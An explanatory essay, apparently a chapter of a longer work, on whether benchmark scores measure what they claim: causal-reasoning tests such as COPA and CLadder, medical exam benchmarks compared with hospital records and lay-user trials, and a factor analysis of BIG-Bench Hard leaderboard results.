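Causal reasoning, which SuperGLUE tests with COPA, is a good sub-capability to trace because researchers have tested it in several ways and part of it has an exact mathematical definition. One can use that definition to work out in advance which mistakes a good test should catch.

### Several abilities under one name

People use "causal reasoning" for at least three abilities. One is judging which cause or effect is more plausible in an everyday story. Another is recalling known causal facts, such as that smoking causes cancer. A third is calculating what would follow from an action, or from a change to past events, given a description of how a system works. A program may be good at recalling causal facts but unable to do these calculations, or the reverse.

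The computer scientist Judea Pearl divided causal questions into three levels. In the table, $X$ is whether a patient takes a drug and $Y$ is whether the patient recovers (1 for yes, 0 for no).

| Level | Example | Notation |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | How often do patients who take the drug recover? | $P(Y=1 \mid X=1)$ |
| Intervention | How often would patients recover if doctors gave all of them the drug? | $P(Y=1 \mid do(X=1))$ |
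| Counterfactual | Would a patient who took the drug and stayed ill have recovered without it? | $P(Y_{X=0}=1 \mid X=1, Y=0)$ |

The $do$ means that someone sets $X$ to a value instead of just observing it. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with chocolate. Countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per head, with a correlation of 0.79, but handing out chocolate would not win a country more prizes. National wealth probably explains both. Something that influences both the supposed cause and the supposed effect is called a confounder.

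### A drug that looks harmful and helps

Suppose 1,000 patients have an illness, half mildly and half severely, and doctors give a drug mostly to the severe cases.

| | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 90 of 100 (90%) | 320 of 400 (80%) |
| Severe cases | 160 of 400 (40%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| All patients | 250 of 500 (50%) | 350 of 500 (70%) |

Overall, patients who took the drug did worse by 20 points. Yet in each group the drug improved recovery by 10 points. Severity is the confounder, because it makes patients likelier to get the drug and less likely to recover. If there is no other confounder, the result of treating everyone, or no one, comes from weighting the two groups by their share of all patients:

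$$P(Y=1 \mid do(X=1)) = 0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.65$$

$$P(Y=1 \mid do(X=0)) = 0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.55$$

So the observed association is −20 points, and the effect of intervening is +10 points. We can also use the figures to answer one counterfactual question. Of the patients who took the drug, 50% recovered, but only 40% would have recovered without it, since four fifths of them were severe cases (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3). What would have happened to one particular patient is harder to determine, because that requires knowing how the drug works in individuals.

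A tester can give a model these figures and ask whether the drug would raise the recovery rate. A model that only compares the overall rates will wrongly answer no, but one that always trusts the within-group figures will pass. To catch the second model too, the tester can keep every number and change the story so that the third variable is a complication the drug often causes. The complication is then part of the drug's effect, and the drug does lower recovery from 70% to 50%. Only a model that uses the causal structure gets both items right. Items in which the association and the effect have the same direction cannot show whether a model confuses the two.

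### COPA and its balanced version

COPA, the Choice of Plausible Alternatives, tests everyday causal judgement. *SemEval-2012 Task 7* (Gordon, Kozareva and Roemmele, 2012) describes its 1,000 questions, half for development and half for testing. Each question gives a short premise and two alternatives, and the system picks the more likely cause or result. For example, if the premise is that a man lost his balance on a ladder, the alternatives are that he fell off or that he climbed up. Both are conceivable, and neither follows strictly from the premise. Two people agreed on all but 26 questions, which the creators replaced.

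Systems at the time scored between 58.8% and 65.4%, compared with 50% for guessing and about 99% for people. Most relied on how often words from the premise and the alternatives occur near each other in large text collections. Gordon and colleagues doubted that such collections could readily supply the necessary information, and suggested that systems might need automated reasoning. By 2019 RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, scored about 88% after pretraining on plain text and further training on COPA's development questions. Text evidently contained more of the necessary information than word counts could extract, although it was unclear what RoBERTa had learned from it.

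*When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* (Kavumba et al., 2019) checked for shortcuts by training RoBERTa on the alternatives without the premise. The model still scored 59.6%, even though the right answer can't be known without the premise. This was partly because some words appeared more often in correct alternatives than in incorrect ones. For example, when "a" appeared in only one of the two alternatives, that alternative was correct 57.5% of the time.

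They then wrote a mirrored version of each of the 500 development questions, with the same alternatives but a new premise that makes the other one correct. In one original question, the cause of "The woman hummed to herself" is "She was in a good mood". In the mirrored question the woman trembles, and the cause is "She was nervous". Since every alternative is now right once and wrong once, its wording alone doesn't indicate whether it is correct. People found the mirrored questions almost as easy, answering 97% correctly compared with 100% of the originals.

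To see how much the cues mattered, Kavumba and colleagues divided the original test questions into 190 easy ones, which a model could reliably answer without the premise, and 310 hard ones, which it could not. BERT scored 83.9% on the easy questions and 71.9% on the hard ones when trained on the original questions, and 74.7% and 74.4% when trained on the balanced set. RoBERTa scored 91.6% and 85.3% after the original training, and about 89% on both groups after the balanced training. So BERT had used the cues, but both models could do most of the task without them. This is reassuring compared with the collapse of MNLI-trained models on HANS.

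It applies only to cues from single words in the alternatives. *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?* (2022) reports that RoBERTa still averaged 78% on COPA when the experimenters scrambled the word order of the answer choices. The paper counts this as evidence of further superficial cues, which is debatable. A person who reads that a man broke his toe, and then sees "hammer", "dropped" and "foot" in any order, can also guess what happened. For COPA, it is hard to distinguish superficial associations from the causal knowledge its questions are supposed to test.

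### CLadder and what its scores can show

CLadder, which Jin and colleagues released in 2023, tests formal calculation at Pearl's three levels. As *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) describes it, each item combines a causal graph (a diagram of which variables influence which), a query, a program that computes the answer, and a template that turns everything into English. A typical item gives the probability that an alarm rings when people do and do not drink coffee, and asks whether drinking coffee makes the alarm more likely to ring. All answers are yes or no. Some versions use invented words or defy common sense, so that knowledge of the world won't help.

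GPT-4 originally scored 62%, and scores have since risen above 90%. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) examined what such scores show. They generated 9,866 new items and found that a random forest, a simple statistical classifier, could predict 87% of the answers when trained on surface features. These features included question length, the presence of certain phrases, and which of the first two probabilities is larger.

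The most common shortcut is to compare the first two probabilities, which is the correct calculation when nothing confounds them. But the shortcut's success means that CLadder contains few items like the drug example. Clarke and colleagues also deleted the background conditions and the causal graph from the questions, and five leading models lost only 0.6 to 4.2 points. On pairs of items with the same numbers and opposite answers, any model would have had to guess after this deletion.

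Deleting some or all of the probabilities made the questions unanswerable, yet models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Clarke and colleagues think the most likely explanation for the high scores is that models were trained on CLadder items and learned the patterns its generator produces. Models could have seen the items, since copies of the dataset are all over the internet. Such exposure would also raise scores, as four small models that began between 52% and 64% all scored above 80% after training on 2,000 items.

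Their own results by question type fit this explanation only partly.

| Question type | Random forest | GPT-5.5, with reasoning | GPT-5.6 Sol, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 86.8% | 94.7% | 93.5% |
| Average effect of an intervention | 96.8% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| Effect on those who received the treatment | 99.0% | 88.6% | 88.3% |
| Collider bias | 100.0% | 94.5% | 69.7% |
| Adjusting for a confounder (74 items) | 62.2% | 92.4% | 92.4% |
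| Counterfactual under fixed rules | 48.6% | 94.0% | 93.4% |

Collider bias is the false impression that two causes are related, created by looking only at cases where their shared effect occurred. In CLadder, the correct answer to these items depends only on whether the question is phrased as a negative. A model that had learned the question generator's patterns should score highest on them, but GPT-5.6 Sol, the newest OpenAI model in the study, got only 70% right. On counterfactuals with fixed rules, where the random forest did no better than chance, both OpenAI models exceeded 93%. Letting GPT-5.5 reason before answering also raised its overall score from 81.4% to 94.7%, a larger gain than pattern recognition alone would be likely to produce. These models probably do calculate the answers to many items, but Clarke and colleagues are right in their main point that the total score cannot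 show how many.

A separate score for each of Pearl's levels would be of limited help, because researchers assign the same types of question to different levels. Clarke and colleagues place collider bias at the level of observation and the effect on treated patients at the level of intervention. *Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) places collider bias at the level of intervention and the effect on treated patients at the level of counterfactuals.

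CLadder also leaves out much of what a person needs to reason about causes. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that every item supplies the causal structure and all the necessary figures. A high score is therefore no evidence that a model would notice a missing confounder in a real medical study or decline to draw a conclusion from inadequate data. This is construct underrepresentation, as described in the first section, at least if "causal reasoning" includes such judgement.

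### Inference or recalled facts

Zečević and colleagues gave the best-known argument that language models are "causal parrots", which only recite causal claims. It starts from a theorem that observations alone, without causal assumptions, cannot settle what would happen under an intervention. Passively collected data therefore seems unable to teach a model about causes unless, like text, it contains conclusions that people have already drawn. For example, a model can learn from an encyclopedia that higher places are colder without inferring it from measurements.

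The argument concerns where knowledge of causal structure comes from, so it applies less to success on CLadder, where the question supplies the structure and the model only has to calculate. Any claim that models succeed on CLadder through recall therefore needs experimental evidence.

Yu and Zhou replaced the meaningful names in CLadder questions with symbols such as $X_1$ and left the numbers unchanged. On questions about interventions, the average accuracy of nine large open-weight models fell from 64.2% to 57.5%. In a separate set of five smaller models, accuracy fell most on topics about which people have strong causal beliefs, such as vaccines (21 points) and smoking (12 points), but rose on questions about water. This pattern is good evidence that models' answers depend partly on prior associations with a topic.

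Other parts of the study are weaker. The substitution sometimes made the question unclear. In one printed example, the text still describes people who "drink coffee", but the final question asks about "$X_2$ coffee", so a reader has to guess that the two mean the same thing. Yu and Zhou reply that the effect disappears on CLadder's invented-word questions, but models were already near chance on those, so their scores had little room to fall. Replacing every noun also lowered scores by 30 points on CRASS and 18 on e-CARE, two tests of everyday causal judgement. Much of that loss was unavoidable, since a reader can't tell what made a man fall without knowing whether he was on a ladder or a sofa. Most of the models also had to answer immediately. For DeepSeek-R1, which reasons first, the drop on CLadder was 3.2 points.

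Chi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They found that models were good at causal questions about common knowledge but poor at discovering new causal relations or estimating particular quantities, and they attributed the successes to associations in the training text. If that is right, models should do better on items they were trained on. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) compares causal items that were in a model's training data with items that were not, and reports no benefit from exposure. This result complicates the explanation but does not refute it, because a model may retain nothing from a sentence in its training data.

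The best evidence for inference comes from training models on systems they cannot recall anything about. *CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) had language models write small causal systems as computer programs, with meaningless four-letter variable names, and ran the programs to get the correct answers. The model being tested has to predict the value of every variable after an intervention or in a counterfactual, so it can't succeed by guessing yes or no. Training raised a small model's score from 14.7% to 39.2% on new systems of this kind. Its score also rose from 18.3% to 31.1% on medical systems, which were absent from its training, so it must have learned something about the procedure. GPT-5.5, without this training, scored 44.7% on the meaningless systems and 60.9% on the medical ones. Familiar names may have helped it, or the medical systems may be easier.

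Chen, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?*, got a larger improvement. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 3,500 generated problems, rewarding correct final answers. On CaLM, a benchmark that requires numerical answers, the model scored 93.5%, compared with 55.4% for OpenAI's o3. They built the training problems using CaLM's own method, so familiarity with the format must explain some of the lead. Clarke and colleagues object that the study did not investigate whether the gains came from reasoning or from shortcuts. This seems too harsh, because Chen, Chen and Lu built one test set by rewording the problems, on which their two best training methods still averaged 85.7%, and another from problems that a model can solve only by adjusting for confounders. The answers must also be exact numbers, so a model cannot get them right through a bias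 towards yes or no.

Scores on CounterBench, a set of 1,200 counterfactual questions with nonsense names, can depend heavily on the prompt. Clarke and colleagues told several OpenAI models to answer in one word. All of them, including GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning switched on, scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, and Clarke and colleagues took this to mean that success on CLadder does not generalise. But in *CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the test, the much older GPT-4o scored 52.8% with a plain prompt and 75.8% with one that led it through the steps. Some models had answered every question of a given type the same way, which yields exactly 50% because the answers are balanced. GPT-5.6 Sol is unlikely to be worse at counterfactuals than GPT-4o, so its chance-level score may be partly due to the prompt.

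Together, the results suggest that recent models can carry out causal calculations and that familiar content also influences their answers. How much each contributes depends on the model, the prompt and the items. Scores based on exact answers about invented systems come much closer to measuring calculation alone than scores on yes-or-no questions about smoking, which reflect both influences.

### The link to language understanding

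Even a flawless test of causal reasoning would not show how causal reasoning relates to language understanding. Causal reasoning may be part of language understanding. Someone who reads that a man lost his balance on a ladder and does not expect him to fall has arguably missed some of what the sentence conveys. If so, language understanding is a composite, and its score should by definition include causal items, as SuperGLUE's average includes COPA. Better causal reasoning would then raise the total but would not necessarily improve any other part.

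Models might instead need causal reasoning to do well on other comprehension tasks. Gordon and colleagues imagine that systems will eventually need it to understand text as people do. Kavumba and colleagues call it "an important prerequisite for natural language understanding". Both papers state this as motivation without testing it. If they are right, poor causal reasoning should limit scores on other language tasks, and training that improves causal reasoning should raise those scores.

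Causal reasoning could also be a separate ability that people happen to test in words. Astorga and colleagues present the same kind of causal system as program code and as prose, and a model trained only on the code version improved on the prose version too. Causal reasoning may even depend on language ability. *Improving Commonsense Causal Reasoning* (2021) describes everyday causal judgement as requiring linguistic parsing, logical inference and knowledge of the world, such as the fact that bananas become edible when they ripen.

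Whether causal reasoning is part of understanding language probably depends on which ability the term refers to. Expecting the man to fall is plausibly part of understanding the sentence. Adjusting a recovery rate for severity looks more like statistics, and many people who understand English well cannot do it.

A correlation between causal scores and language scores would be hard to interpret. Larger models tend to do better on both, and tests of reasoning and of knowledge are hard to tell apart in model scores. Some of the correlation would also come from the design of the causal tests. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025) notes that CLadder requires a model to interpret a story and identify the type of question before it calculates anything. The study therefore introduces its own dataset, RLCausal, which states the causal graph directly.

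Training experiments are more informative, but those described here mostly measure transfer from one causal task to another. In *NoisyCausal* (2026), for example, training on synthetic causal problems raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on human-written causal questions from 44.2% to 49.3%. Chen, Chen and Lu also tested models on three mathematics benchmarks, but even a clear gain there would show only an improvement in mathematics. None of these studies tests whether better causal reasoning produces better language understanding.

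Research on other abilities gives some reason for caution, because training a model on an apparent prerequisite does not always improve the ability that seems to require it. *Testing the Limits of Fine-Tuning for Improving Visual Cognition* (2025) trained models that take images as input, either to judge whether a tower of blocks is stable or to reason about what would happen to a pile of blocks if something changed. Training on either task alone did not help with the other, even though judging stability seems to be a prerequisite for the second task. Models trained on both tasks could do both.

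The method of training can also matter as much as its content. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) reports that models trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, also improved on other tasks, including some that need little reasoning. Models trained to imitate worked solutions often got worse on tasks that need little reasoning. A fair test of the upper link would therefore train two copies of a model by the same method, one on causal problems and the other on equally difficult non-causal problems, and compare them on comprehension tasks that involve no causal questions. The first copy should score higher if causal reasoning is a requirement that the model had not yet met, and the two should score about the same if it is a separate ability or a part that improves on its own.

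## Medical examinations: does knowledge carry over to helping patients?

Nobody has yet tested whether better causal reasoning improves language understanding, but researchers have run experiments on a similar link in medicine. The usual medical benchmark is MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination. A typical question describes a patient in a paragraph, called a vignette, and asks for the diagnosis or the right drug. People infer from a high score that a model has medical knowledge and could therefore help doctors or patients.

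Inferring from exam scores that a model can help patients is common. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, looked at the 100 most cited papers on medical language models and found that 60% relied on public benchmarks made from medical exams, most often MedQA. They point out that the licensing exam checks whether a person has the basic knowledge required to practise, and that examiners refined it over decades by observing people. No comparable record exists for language models. Human candidates have also seen patients under supervision, so the exam doesn't have to cover everything a doctor does.

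Much of what a medical exam leaves out concerns the conversation with the patient. A vignette supplies facts that a doctor would normally have to ask for. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis based on the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. Exam questions also list the possible answers, and they cannot show whether a worried person would understand the advice and follow it. Recognising urgency is another skill, because a diagnosis does not always determine how soon the patient needs care. If exam scores are used to claim that a model can help patients, these omissions are construct underrepresentation.

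### Exam answers and hospital records

Alaa and colleagues tested MedQA against records from a large academic medical centre. For each question, they took the correct answer, a drug or a diagnosis, and found ten notes in which a doctor had included it in the assessment and plan for a patient. They then compared each model's accuracy on the questions with its accuracy on the matching cases, where the model had no list of answers to choose from.

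| Model | MedQA | Hospital cases | Cases whose question the model got right | Cases whose question it got wrong (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | 18% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | 41% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | 19% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | 11% |

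Across these seven models, the correlation between the first two columns of figures is about zero (−0.06), though Alaa and colleagues call it modest. Without GPT-4, which often gave no answer on real notes, it is 0.18. Llama 3 came sixth on the exam questions and first on the hospital cases.

They also count the third column against MedQA, because it is not much higher than the second. That comparison is too harsh, since the second column already includes the cases in the third. The last column gives a fairer one. If $Q$ means that a model answered the exam question correctly and $R$ that it got a matching hospital case right, then

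$$P(R) = P(R \mid Q)\,P(Q) + P(R \mid \text{not } Q)\,(1 - P(Q))$$

For PMY MedLlama this gives 0.36 = 0.45 × 0.75 + 0.09 × 0.25, if the overall figure covers the cases matched to all the questions. So the model did about five times as well on cases whose exam question it had answered correctly as on the others. The gap between the two accuracies is at least 27 points for four of the seven models, but only 3 points for GPT-4. Part of this gap may exist because some diseases are easy to recognise in any setting. MedQA seems to measure knowledge that matters for real cases, but it was poor at ranking the models, which is what people mostly use it for.

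Seven models are too few for the result to be conclusive, and Alaa and colleagues present the test only as a proof of concept. They acknowledge that two cases with the same answer may not be clinically similar. They also found that the hospital notes mentioned far more medical concepts than the vignettes did, many of them irrelevant to the decision, which may partly explain the drop in accuracy. MedQA also had too many questions about diagnosis and too few about treatment.

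### Members of the public with a chatbot

Hospital notes still present a case as a doctor wrote it up. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the information has to come from a layperson. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday health problems and agreed on the right response to each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions worth considering for each scenario.

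Between August and October 2024, Bean and colleagues randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios as though they were the patient, choosing a level of care and naming the medical conditions that led them to choose it. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses.

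The models also did the task alone, with the full text of each scenario.

| Model | Names a relevant condition, alone | Mentions one in conversation with a participant | Chooses the right level of care, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Even without users, the models were much better at naming a condition than at judging its urgency. Participants who used them named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They chose the right level of care about as often as the control group but were worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times higher, which corresponds to a 46% chance rather than 33%.

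The scoring may exaggerate the gap between models and people. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, so answers that named more conditions were more likely to be counted as correct, and participants named only 1.33 on average. The comparison with the control group is more informative because that group answered the same questions under the same scoring rule.

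The conversations lost information in both directions. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's opening message left out necessary details, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model could usefully answer. The models were also inconsistent. Two participants described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

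Participants then had trouble using the models' answers. A model typically suggested about two conditions in a conversation, and 34.0% of its suggestions were right. Of the conditions participants listed at the end, 38.7% were right, so participants were barely better than chance at picking out the good suggestions. A model with knowledge of every disease in the scenarios can therefore fail to help a patient because it did not ask about a missing symptom or make clear which of its suggestions mattered. Greater knowledge would do little to make up for either failure, and an average score across the three skills could easily hide them.

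### Exam questions and simulated patients as predictors

To check whether exam questions would have revealed the problem, Bean and colleagues selected 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in their scenarios. They compared each model's accuracy on a topic with the results of people who used that model on the matching scenario. The two were largely uncorrelated. On several topics, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

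The difference in scores is not surprising, since multiple-choice questions are easier than open ones. The lack of correlation is more damaging, because exam scores did not predict which topics people would get good help with. However, the evidence is rough, because there were only ten topics, and tinnitus had only six questions, so a single answer changed its score by 17 points.

Simulated patients were little better as a guide to how well the models would help real people. In 300 conversations, GPT-4o played a patient consulting one of the three models. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did, and chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time. Their results were also unnaturally uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong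 one.

The lines relating human results to simulated ones had slopes between 0.20 and 0.33 for the level of care and around zero for conditions. A slope of 1 would have meant that human results rose point for point with simulated ones.

### Benchmarks that score conversations and clinical work

Newer benchmarks are meant to cover more of what doctors do. OpenAI's HealthBench, as *MDIA* (2026) describes it, consists of 5,000 conversations with patients or clinicians, and physicians wrote the criteria for grading the replies. A successor, HealthBench Professional, has 525 tasks selected from 15,079 conversations between physicians and a chatbot. The tasks include advice on care, documentation and medical research. *InclusionMed* (2026), which uses the benchmark in a larger suite, reports a score adjusted for reply length, since longer replies can influence automated grading.

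A benchmark that judges replies against many criteria can give credit for a good question or a clear warning, which MedQA cannot do. But in HealthBench Professional the model writes only the next reply in an existing conversation, and nobody has to act on its advice. The benchmark therefore misses the failure Bean and colleagues found, in which participants received a correct suggestion but left it out of their answers.

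Other benchmarks test particular skills. *CARE-Bench* (2026) scores triage, or advice on what care a patient needs and how soon. A model given the message "I feel dizzy" is expected to ask for the missing information and add brief safety precautions. PhysicianBench, also part of *InclusionMed*, has 100 cases in which a model works with electronic health records. Its 670 checkpoints combine automatic checks of what the model did to the record with grading of its reasoning and documentation.

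It is unknown whether any of these scores predict patients' outcomes. *MDIA* calls the HealthBench benchmarks technical proxies, not clinical validation, and notes the potential conflict of interest when a company that sells models also supplies the benchmark. The new scores do not simply reproduce the exam ranking. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that Gemini led on licensing questions with 97.4%, while GPT led on open-ended conversations with 88.0% to Gemini's 79.3%. The rankings did agree on the larger differences, since all three general models beat two specialised clinical tools on both tests, but agreement between benchmarks is not evidence about patients.

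### Measuring urgency

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool developed alongside HealthBench. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 vignettes, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race or a relative's reassurance. In 52% of responses to clear emergencies, the tool recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department.

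That widely quoted figure comes from 64 responses to four vignettes covering only two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In one asthma case, the tool identified an early sign of failing breathing but concluded that it did not prove immediate danger. In a supplementary test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, it never underestimated the urgency. The tool therefore seems to have had trouble with emergencies that depend on how an illness is developing, but two illnesses are weak evidence for an overall error rate.

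The format of the test mattered too. Each prompt required a letter from A to D and did not allow clarifying questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) varied these conditions with newer general models in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. In an asthma case of their own, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in 0 of 25 attempts when it had to choose a letter and in 25 of 25 when it could answer freely. GPT-5.2 rose from 4 of 25 to 25 of 25. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

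On the original four emergency vignettes, however, free answers looked worse. Six models underestimated the urgency in 17% of responses to the exact prompts, in 21% when they had to answer a patient-style message with a letter, and in 50% when they answered the same message freely. Every free answer scored as an error recommended same-day care, which the graders placed in the 24-to-48-hour category. Of all the free answers, 60% made more urgent care depend on something the patient should check or report.

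Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how graders classify it. Their results still make it hard to attribute the 52% to the model alone, because some of it could be construct-irrelevant variance from the answer format. The ban on questions also meant that the test, like the exam, didn't measure how well the model questions a patient. Asking whether the patient can finish a sentence may be the best response to an asthma attack of unclear severity, but a test limited to one message can't give credit for it.

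### A necessary condition, and newer models

Exam scores are defensible as a minimum requirement. A model that has never learned about subarachnoid haemorrhage cannot warn anyone about it, and an exam is an easy way to find such gaps. Alaa and colleagues themselves expect benchmarks to remain the easiest way to evaluate new models. This is a good reason to require the knowledge, but a weaker one to require any particular score. Llama 3 was the most accurate model on their hospital cases even though it scored 54% on MedQA, below the roughly 60% that human candidates need to pass. And once the leading models all score above 90%, passing is little help in deciding which of them to trust with patients.

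A more serious objection to Bean and colleagues' study is that its models are more than two years old. Current models have more knowledge and may be better at getting information through questions, so the 34.5% is not a reliable estimate of how people would do with a chatbot today. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models would probably score higher on medical benchmarks, but consider it unclear whether real users would benefit.

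Newer models tested without users have had mixed results. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found that the chatbots were good at detecting psychiatric emergencies but tended to overstate urgency. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three models on respiratory questions. GPT-5.5 did best, but all three sometimes underestimated urgency and missed warning signs.

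Trials with trained users suggest that the benefit depends on the user and the task. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, students with a language model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, against 32.4% for those without. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* summarises two trials in which qualified doctors gained less from the older GPT-4. The model made no clear difference to their diagnostic reasoning (median scores of 76% with it and 74% without) but raised their scores on managing patients by 6.5 points. Medical students can describe a case in the terms a model needs and judge its suggestions, which may be why they did much better than the participants in Bean and colleagues' study.

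Studies with real patients are only beginning to appear. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports a clinic study of history-taking, the skill that exams most obviously omit. The supervising physicians never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons, though they corrected or added to as many as six. The study took place at one hospital, was funded by Google's parent company and had no comparison group, so it shows that a chatbot can take histories under supervision but not that patients fare better as a result.

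The most relevant trials of laypeople using newer models have no published results yet. One in China, listed in AI Analytics' *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, enrolled 6,360 people to compare DeepSeek with a search engine and finished in July 2025. Another, described in Tundra Space's *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public*, is recruiting participants to compare a standard chatbot with a structured one designed to address incomplete accounts of symptoms and misread advice. If people do better with the structured chatbot, that would be good evidence that problems in the conversation, more than gaps in medical knowledge, were limiting their performance.

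## BIG-Bench Hard: looking for separate abilities in leaderboard scores

Researchers who study medical exams start with a named ability and ask whether scores reflect it. Researchers can also start with the scores. They collect many models' results on many tests, see which results rise and fall together, and treat each cluster as a sign of a separate ability. This approach doesn't require listing the sub-capabilities in advance, a step that the designers of GLUE and SuperGLUE skipped. Kearns (2025) tried it with BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult tasks for language models, in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*.

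### Nineteen subtasks and 4,395 models

BIG-Bench Hard consists of 23 tasks from BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tasks by 450 contributors. Its creators chose tasks on which no language model had yet beaten the average human rater. As with SuperGLUE, the selection depended partly on what models of the time did badly, and nobody chose the tasks to represent the parts of reasoning.

The tasks in BIG-Bench Hard vary widely. In "Boolean expressions", the model evaluates strings such as "not ((not not True))". In "Snarks" it detects sarcasm, and in "Geometric shapes" it works out what a piece of drawing code would draw. In "Causal judgement", it reads a short story and predicts how a typical person would answer a question about causes. In one story, a man shoots at his neighbour and misses, but the bullet bounces off a boulder and hits the neighbour. This is another meaning of "causal reasoning",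 since the right answer is whatever most people would say.

Kearns took the scores from the Open LLM Leaderboard, where the company Hugging Face published results for openly available models until March 2025. After he dropped models with missing results, 4,395 remained, ranging from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). He used 19 of the 23 tasks because the leaderboard did not report the other four for every model. All 19 were multiple-choice, and the leaderboard's software took the option letter that a model gave the highest probability as its answer. Models could not work through a problem in writing first, so the scores may be of little use for judging models that depend on doing so.

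### One dominant factor

Models that did well on one subtask tended to do well on the others. The average rank correlation between subtasks was 0.64. The highest, 0.93, was between two tasks that involve looking up attributes in a list, one about penguins and one about coloured objects. The lowest, 0.11, was between "Sports understanding" and a logic puzzle called "Web of lies".

To decide how many factors to look for, Kearns used parallel analysis, which compares the real table of scores with random tables of the same size. Each dimension's eigenvalue measures how much variation lies along it, with 1 equal to the variation of a single subtask. A dimension is worth keeping if its eigenvalue is larger than chance alone would produce. Five dimensions met this criterion. The largest eigenvalue was 11.70, so one dimension carried about as much variation as 12 of the 19 subtasks.

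Kearns then fitted an ordinary factor analysis with five factors. One factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the subtasks shared, and it had the largest loading on 15 of them. The other four subtasks, which included some of the harder ones, such as keeping track of shuffled objects, loaded most heavily on a second factor that accounted for 16%. A curve based only on parameter count explained 47% of the variation in the models' scores on the first factor. Kearns concludes that this factor mostly reflects model size, and that the analysis picked out a design choice instead of an ability.

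### Removing the effect of size

He checked how much of the agreement between subtasks was due to size by first predicting each score from size alone. For model $j$ with $n_j$ parameters, the predicted score on subtask $i$ is

$$\hat{B}_{ij} = c_i + \frac{1 - c_i}{1 + e^{-\alpha_i(\log n_j - \beta_i)}}$$

This is the item response formula from the first section with two changes. Model size replaces ability, and the curve starts at $c_i$, the score expected from guessing, instead of at zero. $\beta_i$ is the log size at which a model scores halfway between guessing and a perfect score, and $\alpha_i$ determines how steeply scores rise around that point. On a subtask with two options, a model whose log size equals $\beta_i$ should score 75%. If it scores 80%, the extra 5 points are its residual, the part of the score that size does not explain.

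Model size explained 52% of the variation in scores on "Ruin names", a task about humorous changes to names, but only 12% on "Web of lies". When Kearns correlated the residuals instead of the scores, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and a few pairs of subtasks became slightly negatively correlated. The largest eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34. Size therefore accounts for some of the correlation between subtasks, but most of it remained after the correction.

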